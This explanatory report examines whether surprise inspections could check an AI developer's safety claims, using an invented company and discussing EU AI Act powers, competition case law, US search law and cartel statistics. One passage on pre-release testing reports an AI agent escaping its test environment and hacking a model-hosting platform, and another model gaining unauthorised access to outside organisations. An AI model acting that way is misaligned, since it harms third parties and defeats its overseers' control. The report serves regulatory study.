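# What unannounced on-site inspections can reveal about an AI developer's safety claims

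## What safety claims, document requests and surprise inspections are

A safety claim is a statement that an AI developer makes about its training data, evaluation results or internal safety decisions, for example by reporting a model's scores on tests for dangerous abilities or explaining who decided that it was ready for release. The people who rely on these claims include customers, investors, insurers and regulators, few of whom ever see the underlying records. Much of their information comes from a model card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe it and summarise its test results.

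Such statements are hard to check from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to check, since outsiders cannot try them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the risks of those models if no outside party can check its reports.

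An authority with legal powers has two main ways to get around this. It can demand records from the company in writing, or send officials to inspect the company's offices without warning.

### Tolland AI and the records behind its claims

Tolland AI is an invented company that will serve as the example from here on. It has released a language model and makes three claims about it:

- (a) it removed hazardous biology texts from the training data;
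- (b) the model scored below a danger threshold on a biology test, the threshold being a score above which Tolland had promised not to release without extra safeguards;
- (c) its safety committee approved the release before launch.

Claim (a) resembles real cases. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered biological-threat material out of the pretraining data, the text a language model first learns from. On fill-in-the-blank questions about proxy knowledge (material that stands in for the truly dangerous kind), the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities suffered only slightly. The method can work, and Tolland's files can show whether Tolland used it. A developer typically gathers text, runs filter code that decides which documents to drop, stores the rest, and sets the training run to read the stored files. The data manifest lists the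 files or sources that engineers configured the run to read. Training logs record when the run started, what it loaded, and where it stopped or restarted. If claim (a) is true, the filter existed before the run began, the manifest lists the filtered files, and the logs show the run loading them.

The main record for claim (b) is the evaluation log, the computer-generated record of a test run. It contains the model version, prompts, settings, outputs and scores. The version matters because a model changes throughout training. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A score applies only to the checkpoint tested and the conditions of the test. It can change when testers reword the prompts or alter the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in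 steps. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers put prompts, scaffolding and scoring criteria in a technical annex, so that others can repeat the tests and auditors can use the information.

People write most of the records behind claim (c). These include minutes, chat messages, emails and drafts of the risk report, the document in which a developer sets out the dangers it sees in a model and what it is doing about them. Checking the claim means establishing both that the committee approved and that it did so before launch, so dates matter a great deal. A file's metadata, which records who created or changed it and when, can help to establish the right date when the minutes get it wrong. Records written by people are also the easiest to tidy, because a secretary writing up a meeting knows that somebody may one day read the minutes, while a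 training log is produced automatically whether or not anyone is thinking about regulators. Lawyers often take part in release decisions too, so some of the records may be covered by legal professional privilege, which stops an authority from reading or using a company's communications with its lawyers.

### Who does the searching

A document request is a written demand from an authority for information or records, which the company gathers itself. Suppose officials ask Tolland for all its biology test results. Someone at Tolland, probably a lawyer, decides which systems to search, whose files to include and whether an abandoned test run counts as a result. The authority sees only what Tolland sends. Even an honest company can miss relevant records this way. The company also learns what interests the authority before it replies, which a dishonest company could use to decide what to hide.

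In an unannounced inspection, officials visit business premises without warning, choose what to look at, examine and copy records, and question staff. The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024) describes how this works in EU competition cases. A formal act called an inspection decision orders the inspection and sets its subject matter and purpose. Inspectors may search cloud services, servers, laptops and phones. They may ask staff for oral explanations, which are on-the-spot answers about facts or documents within the subject matter. They may also make a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of stored data that they can search in place of the original. If the visit ends before they have finished selecting documents, they may take a sealed copy to Brussels and finish there, which is called a continued inspection. The Commission can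 fine a company up to 1% of its previous year's turnover for obstruction, which means hindering any of this, for example by deleting messages or breaking a seal.

The Court of Justice set out the legal reasoning for a power to search in *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), a case about a German chemicals company. It held that a right to enter premises would serve no useful purpose if officials could only ask for documents they could identify precisely in advance. The same reasoning applies readily to Tolland. An official who has never heard of a particular test run cannot ask for it by name, and if the official makes a general request, Tolland decides what it covers.

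Surprise and the freedom to search usually come together, but an authority can have one without the other. According to the International Competition Network's *Anti-Cartel Enforcement Manual* (2025), which competition authorities wrote for one another, some jurisdictions let officials arrive unannounced and demand evidence but not search for it, while others require the authority to notify the company before it comes. In the Hoechst case, the Commission lost the advantage of surprise. Its officials first arrived on 20 January 1987, but the company refused to submit, and they carried out the inspection on 2 and 3 April, after a Frankfurt court had issued a warrant. The refusal gave the company ten weeks' warning and cost it 55,000 ecu (the forerunner of the euro) in penalties.

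An authority that fears that a company will delete evidence, but cannot visit it yet, can use a preservation order. This is a weaker tool than an inspection, since it requires the company to keep specified data and documents but not to hand them over yet. The International Competition Network suggests preservation orders for agencies whose law allows a raid only as a last resort.

The amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) allow the AI Office to carry out remote or on-site inspections. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems. People can use a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, for many tasks, and the Act treats these models separately from the AI systems that companies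 build on them.

### Four ways a claim can mislead

A safety claim can be unreliable because a record behind it is false or missing, because the developer reported accurate records selectively, or because an accurately recorded test does not measure what the developer says it measures. In principle, a surprise visit can expose any of these problems except the last.

Some of these faults involve deceit and others may be honest mistakes. Ruling out deceit is harder, even for auditors the company willingly lets in. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI developers on four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, the group judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

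The first case is a false record, such as when a Tolland employee changes a score in the evaluation log, or writes minutes in June for a meeting that supposedly took place in April. Surprise helps because a convincing forgery takes time. Digital records tend to be stored in several places, and the forger has to make all of them agree. The OECD's *Investigative Powers in Practice* (2018), a background note on digital inspections for competition authorities, points out that metadata may show a document's author and the dates on which someone created or altered it. Investigators can also quickly find out whether two supposedly identical copies of a log differ by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes. Surprise and these checks are of little use if the forger finished a year ago and no original survives.

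Records go missing for more varied reasons. Staff may delete them on hearing that an authority is interested. Surprise inspections address this case most directly because they leave staff little or no time to do it. If staff deleted the files long before, officials depend on backups and whatever traces remain. Or nobody may have made a record, because the safety committee settled the matter in a corridor or did not meet at all. A gap can itself be informative, and the OECD gives the example of an employee with few or no emails for a certain period. If Tolland's committee members message each other every week of the year except the week before launch, an inspector has good reason to ask them why. The explanation may be innocent, since the company may delete chats automatically on a fixed schedule, or the members may have been in the same room all week.

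Checks for forgery won't catch selective reporting, because every record is genuine. Suppose Tolland ran its biology test on five checkpoints, one of them scored above the threshold, and the model card reports a run that scored below it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists selective testing and disclosure among the weaknesses of current practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general scheme for reporting tests, includes questions for developers about unpublished "file-drawer" results and about whether the published scores came from a different version of the model than the released one.

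If officials asked for the results behind Tolland's model card, they would get a truthful answer and miss the omitted runs. They might find them by asking for every biology run on every checkpoint, if Tolland answered fully. To expose the omission, officials need to compare the complete list of runs with the published one, which depends mainly on who compiles the complete list. Surprise makes it more likely that this list still exists when officials arrive.

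Now suppose that Tolland ran the test once, on the released model, and reported the score faithfully, but presents it as proof that the model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, when the test was only a multiple-choice quiz. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a milder real example, of reports that may describe a model as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. The question format alone can also matter. In *Deep Ignorance*, data filtering did slightly better than circuit-breaking, a safeguard added after the main training, on fill-in-the-blank questions, but slightly worse on multiple choice. A developer acting in good faith could therefore reach a different view of which safeguard was better depending on the format it picked.

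Officials could copy every file in Tolland's offices and still not know whether the quiz measured the danger. They might find a message in which a researcher called the quiz too easy, which would be useful evidence of what Tolland knew. Judging the quiz itself takes someone who can rerun it or design a better one. A resident evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, is better placed to do that than an inspector with a few days on site.

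### Why the experience comes from cartels

The European Commission (2008) defines a cartel as an illegal secret agreement between competitors to fix prices, restrict supply or divide up markets. According to the OECD (2007), the most important part of a cartel case is proving that the agreement existed, and direct evidence is hard to get because the members work in secret and often do not cooperate. The evidence may be only some emails and notes inside the companies, which anyone with access can destroy in minutes, so authorities had good reason to inspect without warning. They have also had decades to gain experience, since Regulation No 17 of 1962, as reproduced by the online law library BAILII, already let Commission officials enter premises, examine and copy business records and ask for oral explanations on the spot. Most of what is known about the results of such visits therefore comes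 from cartel cases.

The evidence behind a safety claim is likewise held inside the company and easy to delete. But a cartel needs at least two companies, so a second set of evidence usually exists, and its owner may be tempted to hand it over. Leniency programmes encourage this by cancelling or reducing the fine for a cartel member that confesses and supplies evidence. Under the programme described on the European Commission's *Leniency* page, the first member to report a cartel with enough information to start an investigation pays no fine, provided it meets the programme's conditions. Tolland has no accomplice whose files might contradict its own, so the closest equivalent to a leniency applicant is an employee who is willing to talk. However, an inspector may find more written evidence at Tolland than in a cartel case, because cartel members can agree to write nothing down, while training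 or testing a model almost inevitably leaves computer records of much of what happened.

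## Who may enter an AI developer's premises, and on what grounds

Officials need legal authority to enter Tolland's offices before they can search its records there. The EU's AI Office has this authority under *Article 75a*, which lawmakers added to the AI Act in July 2026 in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the office's new powers began. The article covers AI systems, such as chatbots, but not the general-purpose models they run on, and all three of Tolland's claims are about its model.

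### What officials may do inside

Article 75a lets AI Office officials enter a company's business premises, land or property in the Union. They may examine books, data and other material on any medium, take copies, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They may also ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers, subject to the right against self-incrimination. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors to help, which it may need to do if its own staff cannot interpret training logs.

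If the company resists, the national authority must help, and may call in the police. Some countries also require a judge to authorise the entry, in which case the AI Office must apply for permission. It may also apply as a precaution. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious the suspected breach is. But the judge cannot ask for the AI Office's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can decide whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

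EU competition law divides the work between courts in the same way. Advocate General Nils Wahl, who advised the Court of Justice in a case about the railway company Deutsche Bahn, thought the national judge's review was so narrow that the judge was very unlikely to refuse. So a company with a good objection will usually have to raise it after officials have left with their copies.

In a cartel case, the Commission can search the homes of managers and staff as well as company premises, if it reasonably suspects that they keep relevant business records there and a national court agrees. Article 75a mentions only the company's own premises, so the AI Office probably could not enter a Tolland engineer's home to inspect a laptop kept there.

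### Whether the visit can be a surprise

Article 75a appears to let the AI Office carry out inspections without notice, although it does not use the word "unannounced". It allows the AI Office to inspect under Article 14(4)(d) and (e) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the general law on checking products sold in the EU. Point (d) lets authorities carry out "unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products". Point (e) lets them enter premises that a business uses, in order to identify breaches and obtain evidence.

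Article 75a does not require officials to warn the company before an inspection. They have to tell it the subject matter and purpose when they conduct the inspection, and the only body they must inform beforehand is the national authority. A developer could try to argue that it is also entitled to notice, citing recital 33 of the Omnibus. There, the European Union's lawmakers explain that Article 75a limits some of the powers it borrows, and that the AI Office may not get round those limits by relying on a related general power. But advance notice to the company is not one of those limits.

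The AI Office must notify a company when it formally opens an investigation, which could still alert the company to a coming inspection. But the Office may use its powers before it opens an investigation, so it can inspect first and notify later.

### Which systems, which duties and which offices

The European Commission's *Article 75* lists two categories of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and the Office can inspect only in connection with those systems. The first category is systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, made both the system and the model. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The first category has exceptions, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that helps run critical infrastructure, and certain systems for police,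 border authorities, banks and courts.

Tolland's own chatbot would fall into the first group. If a separate company built a recruitment tool on Tolland's model, a national authority would supervise that company instead. If the authority could not finish its investigation because it could not get information about the model, it could ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the AI Office would have 30 days to pass on what was relevant. If Tolland only licensed its model to others, the AI Office would have no Tolland system to inspect.

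Even for the chatbot, an inspection can currently cover only a few duties. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, reports that the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. High-risk systems are those the Act regulates most strictly, such as software that ranks job applicants. The postponed requirements include rules on training data, documentation and testing. The bans on certain practices and some transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, already apply. An official could enter Tolland's office to find out why the company presents its chatbot as human, but neither the bans nor the transparency duties cover a concealed biology score.

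Article 2 of the Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that put systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based, but officials may enter only premises inside the EU. If Tolland did its research in California and had a sales office in Dublin, officials could visit the sales office, and what they could see there would depend partly on whether they could open files stored abroad.

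A company may also dispute access to its source code. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives authorities full access to the documentation and datasets behind a high-risk system, but they can see its source code only on a reasoned request. They must also need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have failed to settle the matter through other tests and checks. A company could cite recital 33 to argue that officials may not bypass these conditions by copying the code during a visit. Tolland might argue this about its filter code, which is some of the best evidence for or against claim (a).

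### Powers over the models themselves

For general-purpose models, the Act gives the Commission a different set of tools. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that escalate from documents to evaluations to orders. None of them allows the Commission to enter a developer's premises.

The European Commission starts with an ordinary document request under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. It can demand the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. Tolland's lawyers may answer the request, but Tolland remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

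If the answer is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding documents or access as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

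In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that access can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. This is much more access than most outside testers get. But the regulation has no provision for entering a developer's offices. The only premises it mentions are the Commission's own, where a company's outside lawyers may go to read the case file.

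Access to hosting infrastructure does not seem to include access to the building that houses it, because Article 92 refers to technical means of reaching a model, and an implementing regulation cannot add a power that the Act does not contain. When Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, listed the AI Office's powers for Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, he named model access, independent evaluations, mitigation, restriction and recall, but did not mention inspections.

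For Tolland's claim (b), an evaluation might be more useful than a visit, since experts with access to the weights could rerun the biology test or replace it. Employee-level access might also turn up logs of the tests on earlier checkpoints, if the Commission could show that it needed them for its evaluation. For claim (c), the committee's minutes and chats are not part of the model, so the Commission would have to request them in writing and rely on Tolland to find them.

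Tolland would also know about the evaluation in advance. The Commission has to specify in its decision what access it wants and by when, and the AI Office may talk to the developer before making the request. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and may turn to its formal powers if those fail. This approach is sensible when a company has misunderstood its duties, but it gives a company that is hiding something plenty of time to prepare.

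### The dispute over tests before release

It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. The question gained practical importance in the summer of 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that the AI Office had sent them information requests.

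The Commission says the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It told Soares that this includes the risk of losing control of a model. Constantin reports that lawyers who spoke about the case say the research exemption covers testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious in Soares' article. Gori points out that the Act is product legislation centred on when something goes on the market, and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

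The wording of the exemption supports the lawyers' reading, at least for a model that never leaves the laboratory. The Commission's reading fits the risk better, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it. The exception for real-world testing may not settle the dispute, because its drafters had planned trials in mind, and these tests reached real companies by accident.

Tolland has a weaker claim to the exemption because it has released its model. Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, its developer must be able to show that it evaluated the model, and much of that evidence will date from before the release. An authority that asks for those earlier test records is therefore checking a duty that applies now. If Tolland had kept the model for internal use, it could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

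### Why officials need a suspicion first

Article 75a is vague about how much the AI Office must know before it inspects. The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach to open a formal investigation, but it can inspect before opening one. The paragraph on inspections requires only that they be necessary for the AI Office's tasks. Authorities that check toys or electrical goods make routine visits, and the AI Office might claim the right to do the same. But the article is written on the assumption that national judges will ask about the grounds for suspicion, and recital 33 requires the AI Office to respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private premises.

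The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on Article 75a. Until it does, the safest guide is its case law on competition inspections, whose wording the article largely copies. If the AI Office ignored this case law, it could find out years later that none of its evidence was usable.

Under that case law, the Commission must already have indications of an infringement before it orders a search. These indications need not amount to proof, since the purpose of the search is to find proof. Without this rule, officials could search any company they liked and base their suspicion on what they found. The Court of Justice had already held in Hoechst that companies, too, are protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities.

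In 2002 the Court applied this to Roquette Frères, a French starch company that the Commission suspected of joining a cartel in sodium gluconate, an industrial chemical. The Court held that before a French judge authorised the search, the Commission had to explain in some detail why it had reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the judge could not demand the evidence itself. One reason was that the evidence might identify an informant. It might also do so at Tolland if the suspicion came from one of the few employees who knew about the missing test runs.

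When the Commission sets the subject matter of the inspection, it has to say what it suspects and what it is looking for, though it does not have to reveal everything it knows or settle every legal point. The company can then see why officials have come and which questions and files its duty to cooperate covers.

The Commission got this wrong in Deutsche Bahn. In March 2011 it inspected the company on suspicion of giving its own subsidiaries better prices for the electricity that runs trains. Before the visit, the Commission also told its officials about a complaint against a subsidiary that operated freight terminals, although the inspection decision did not cover that complaint. The officials came across documents about the terminals, and the Commission used them to justify a second inspection and later a third. In 2015 the Court annulled the second and third decisions.

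Officials can act on evidence they find by accident. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court allowed the Commission to open a new inquiry when documents from one inspection happened to point to another infringement. In the Deutsche Bahn case, the problem was that the officials already knew about the other matter when they arrived.

This stops the AI Office from getting around the gap in Article 75a by inspecting Tolland over its chatbot's transparency notices and telling its officials to look for biology scores, which would repeat the Commission's mistake. If officials found such a score by chance, they would have a better case for following it up, for example by demanding the full test records under Article 91. Article 75a allows the information to be used only for the purposes of "this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including its rules on models.

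### When the suspicion covers too little, or the paperwork fails

The EU courts check each part of an inspection decision separately. In 2012 the General Court, which hears most challenges to Commission decisions first, ruled on an inspection of the cable maker Nexans. The inspection decision covered electric cables in general, but the Commission had sufficient grounds only for high-voltage underwater and underground cables, so the court annulled the decision as it applied to other cables.

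The Commission inspected Michelin and other tyre makers in January 2024 on suspicion that they were coordinating prices, partly through public statements. In July 2025 the court again annulled only part of an inspection decision. It found too little to support the suspicion against Michelin for one of the periods covered, but let the rest of the decision stand. Public statements can evidently help to justify a search, which is encouraging for an authority with no informant, because AI developers publish many of them. If Tolland's model card and a later research paper gave different scores for what was supposedly the same test, the discrepancy would be a reasonable starting point for a suspicion.

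In February 2017, the European Commission inspected the French retailers Casino and Intermarché because it suspected them of exchanging sensitive information. Its grounds for suspicion came largely from interviews with their suppliers, which it had not recorded as its own rules required. The General Court annulled only part of the inspection decisions, because the Commission lacked grounds for one of its suspicions. In March 2023, six years after the inspections, the Court of Justice annulled the rest because the Commission could not rely on those interviews and had too little to justify the inspections without them.

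The Court said in Roquette Frères that if the EU courts annul an inspection decision, the Commission may not use the documents it obtained under that decision. If it uses them anyway, the courts can annul its final decision to the extent that it relies on them. If the courts annul only part of the inspection decision, the Commission loses the evidence it could collect only under that part. A small procedural error can therefore benefit a company even if the documents show that the Commission's suspicion was correct.

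This makes the AI Office's first conversation with an informant unusually important. If a Tolland engineer calls to report missing test runs, an official should make a proper record of the call before anyone plans a visit.

### What a decision about Tolland could say

No current EU rule would let officials enter Tolland's offices over its biology tests. If lawmakers extended Article 75a to the duties of model developers, a subject matter along these lines should satisfy the case law:

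> The AI Office suspects that between January and May 2026 Tolland AI omitted biology test results above its own danger threshold from its safety reporting. The inspection covers the model Tolland released in May and its earlier checkpoints. Officials will look for records of biology tests on them, and for messages, drafts and minutes about which results to report.

The AI Office would need evidence for this in its file, such as an employee's recorded statement and a results sheet that does not match the model card. The decision would not have to mention either.

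A fishing version might read:

> The AI Office will check whether Tolland AI develops its models safely and complies with the AI Act. Officials may examine all records about training, testing and governance, and any other matter of concern.

The second version omits what Tolland is suspected of doing, with which model, and when. A Tolland lawyer could not tell whether a request for, say, the company's entire recruitment correspondence was within its scope, and a judge could not tell whether the AI Office had any reason to inspect.

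The narrower draft does not cover claim (a), so officials could not search the training data to see whether the hazardous texts were still there. They could add a sentence about the training data, but they would need separate indications for it, and a court might strike out that sentence and keep the rest. The draft also does not fully cover claim (c). Messages about which results to report may well show what the safety committee knew, but if the AI Office suspected that the committee never approved the release, it would have to state that suspicion in the draft.

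### Entry in the United States

No federal or state AI law in the United States appears to let officials enter a developer's premises to check its safety claims. The best-known state laws on the most capable models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, rely on published safety plans, incident reports and financial penalties. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a false claim by Tolland could violate it. California's attorney general would have to prove the violation with records obtained through subpoenas or a lawsuit.

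Older laws give federal authorities a little more access. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, has a statutory right to examine and copy the documents of companies it is investigating. In 1924 it tried to use this right to search the correspondence of tobacco companies. The Supreme Court refused. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected to "fishing expeditions into private papers", and the Court required some ground for thinking that the papers contained relevant evidence. If Tolland's claims amounted to fraud, for example because it had used them to raise money from investors, federal agents could also ask a judge for an ordinary criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is on the premises.

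Congress or a state could create a new power of entry, within the limits of the Fourth Amendment. The amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner does not consent. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), after the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a federal workplace safety inspector.

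The Court accepted that an agency can get a warrant without suspecting the particular business, provided that it chose the business under a general enforcement plan based on neutral criteria. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection remains a surprise. A US agency authorized by statute to inspect AI developers could therefore inspect each major one in turn, while an EU authority bound by the competition case law would need indications of wrongdoing by each one.

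Inspectors can enter a business in a "closely regulated" industry without a warrant, on the theory that people who go into such a business know officials will watch it. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard where police had checked vehicle numbers and found stolen cars and parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for warrantless inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the law must limit when, where and what officials may inspect, so that the law can substitute for a warrant.

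*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception for closely regulated industries look much narrower. A city ordinance required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and owners who refused risked up to six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck it down 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the majority said the Court had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards) and that ordinary licensing and health rules were not enough to add hotels.

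AI developers would have a strong case that they do not belong on that list either, since they have fewer rules to follow than hotels do. But the majority also observed that running a hotel does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to public welfare, and a legislature could find that the most capable AI models do. A new industry can also qualify. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Court gave nuclear power as an example of an industry that could qualify even though its regulation was recent. For AI developers to qualify, lawmakers would probably have to regulate them in detail first and write clear limits on inspections into the statute. Until then, an agency that wanted to inspect Tolland unannounced would be wise to get a warrant.

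## What past inspections have found, in cartel cases and at AI companies

In 2024 the European Commission published an evaluation of Regulation 1/2003, the law that has governed EU competition investigations since May 2004. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) reports 225 enforcement decisions and more than €42 billion in fines up to August 2024. Those totals cover every kind of competition case, including abuses by dominant companies, so the number of cartels is much lower.

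*Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024) counts 112 cartel decisions between May 2004 and the end of 2022, or about six a year. *Cartel Cases and the Cartel Enforcement Process in the European Union 2001-2015* (Hellwig and Hüschelrath, 2016) reports almost the same pace. From 2001 to 2015, the Commission decided 90 cases involving 600 corporate groups, with between four and ten cases each year.

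National authorities handle far more cases than the Commission. Steppe and colleagues counted 931 prohibition decisions by national authorities, including the UK's, between 2007 and 2022, while the Commission adopted 127. A prohibition decision finds that a company broke the competition rules and orders it to stop.

### How often inspections succeed

The most useful number would be the share of inspections that end in an infringement decision, but no authority appears to publish it, and it cannot be calculated from the available figures. *Dawn Raid Analysis Quarterly*, from the law firm White & Case, recorded 17 raids by European competition authorities in the second quarter of 2024, nine in the third and 17 in the fourth, which suggests a little under 60 a year. The Commission and the national authorities together averaged about 66 prohibition decisions a year between 2007 and 2022, so dividing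 decisions by raids would give a success rate of more than 100%.

The two counts measure different things. An authority can prove an infringement without raiding anyone, a single investigation may involve raids on several companies, and decisions come years after the raids that led to them. The law firm's count is also incomplete. It added the Czech authority only in late 2024, and that authority was the most active in Europe that quarter, with four raids.

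Most competition authorities use dawn raids sparingly. A&O Shearman's *Surge in dawn raid activity signals stricter antitrust scrutiny* covers 31 jurisdictions, of which 24 reported raids in 2024. Those 24 carried out just over 70 raids, an average of about three each.

Calculating a true success rate would require tracking the outcome of every inspection, including those that produced no result. Authorities have little incentive to publicise these.

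Without such a figure, the opinions of people who have been through inspections are useful evidence. Steppe and colleagues asked 208 competition lawyers, some in private practice and some employed by companies, whether unannounced inspections were effective. About 67% said yes, 20% said yes but with room for improvement, and 13% said no. These lawyers usually act for the inspected companies, so they have little reason to flatter the inspectors. Thirty-five of them said that inspections gave the Commission objective and comprehensive evidence. But when asked a related question about efficiency, 21 of 165 respondents doubted that inspections were worth the disruption, saying that more targeted written requests often produced similar results.

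### What the work costs

The Commission told the OECD in 2018 that its officials typically spend less than a working week at a company during an inspection. The cartel cases that Steppe and colleagues studied took an average of 4.49 years from the first investigative step to the decision, with a median of 4.31 years. Appeals can add several more years.

A confession does not seem to make cases much quicker. Cases that ended in a prohibition decision took 4.50 years on average if they began with a leniency application, and 4.17 if the Commission opened them on its own initiative. The comparison is rough because the second group includes cases that were not about cartels, but it suggests that most of the time is spent after the infringement is discovered, when the Commission has to analyse the evidence, set out its objections, show the companies its file and hear their defence.

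Linklaters' *Evaluating EU antitrust procedures*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 evaluation, reports that the Commission had the equivalent of 15.6 full-time employees working on inspections in 2023. Preparing the file for the accused companies to read can take more than 2,000 hours in a single case, which is over a year's work for one person. The Commission found that access to more digital data had not necessarily made it more effective, because the volume to search had grown so fast.

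If a case against Tolland took as long as the average cartel case, the decision would come long after customers had moved on to newer models. It could still punish Tolland and deter other developers. To stop a dangerous release, officials would have to act on what they found in the first few weeks, using a power to order interim measures or restrict the model.

### What a confession does to the results

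Of the 112 cartel decisions in the support study, 91 began with a leniency application. The Commission started the other 21 investigations on its own initiative, about one a year. Informants may have helped with some of those too, because the study counts a case that began with an informal complaint as one the Commission started itself.

An insider makes an inspection much easier. A leniency applicant can tell officials who attended the meetings, when they took place, what code words the members used and who usually took notes. The officials can go straight to the right desks and search the right mailboxes. They can also compare what they find with the applicant's own documents. After the raids, other members often cooperate in return for a smaller fine, and their statements fill in more gaps. By the time the Commission adopts its decision, it can be hard to say how much the inspection contributed.

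The inspections in those 91 cases still served a purpose. A confession from one company is weak evidence against the others, since the applicant has an interest in pleasing the authority, and documents from the others' offices can confirm it. But these cases are little help in predicting how well officials would do if they arrived at Tolland with only a discrepancy between two published scores. The 21 cases without a leniency applicant are a better comparison, but the study covers only investigations that ended in a decision, so it leaves out failed attempts, which would matter most in cases of this kind.

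The success rate of inspections also depends on which companies inspectors visit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors find proof at eight out of ten guilty companies and never accuse an innocent one. If they have good informants and 90 of every 100 companies they visit are guilty, they will find proof at 72. If they instead visit AI developers in rotation, and 20 of every 100 have made a misleading safety claim, they will find proof at 16.

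An inspection that finds nothing would also be less reassuring in the first group, where 18 of the 28 companies that inspectors found nothing against would be guilty, than in the second, where only four of 84 would be. So the public could not know how much a fruitless search of Tolland should reassure them without knowing why officials had gone there.

Mondaq's *Fishing expedition or legitimate dawn raid* reports that leniency applications have fallen sharply and that the Commission has responded by looking for more cases itself. One example is its inspections of Michelin and other tyre makers in January 2024. White & Case reported that in June 2024 the Commission also raided a consultancy it suspected of helping the tyre makers coordinate prices. If investigations that the Commission starts itself regularly end in infringement decisions, they will be better evidence for AI regulators than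 more leniency cases would be.

### The cartels that nobody found

All these figures leave out cartels that the authorities never discovered, as Hellwig and Hüschelrath warn of their own data. Economists have tried to estimate how many such cartels there are.

Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard made the best-known estimate of a cartel's yearly risk of detection in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991). They used the start and end dates of price-fixing conspiracies that the US government had prosecuted to calculate that the risk was at most 13% to 17%. Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal applied the same method to European cartels in 2008 and got about 13%. At that rate, about half of all cartels would still be undiscovered after five years.

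Both estimates are upper bounds because they cover only cartels that the authorities eventually caught. The average risk across all cartels, including those never caught, is probably lower.

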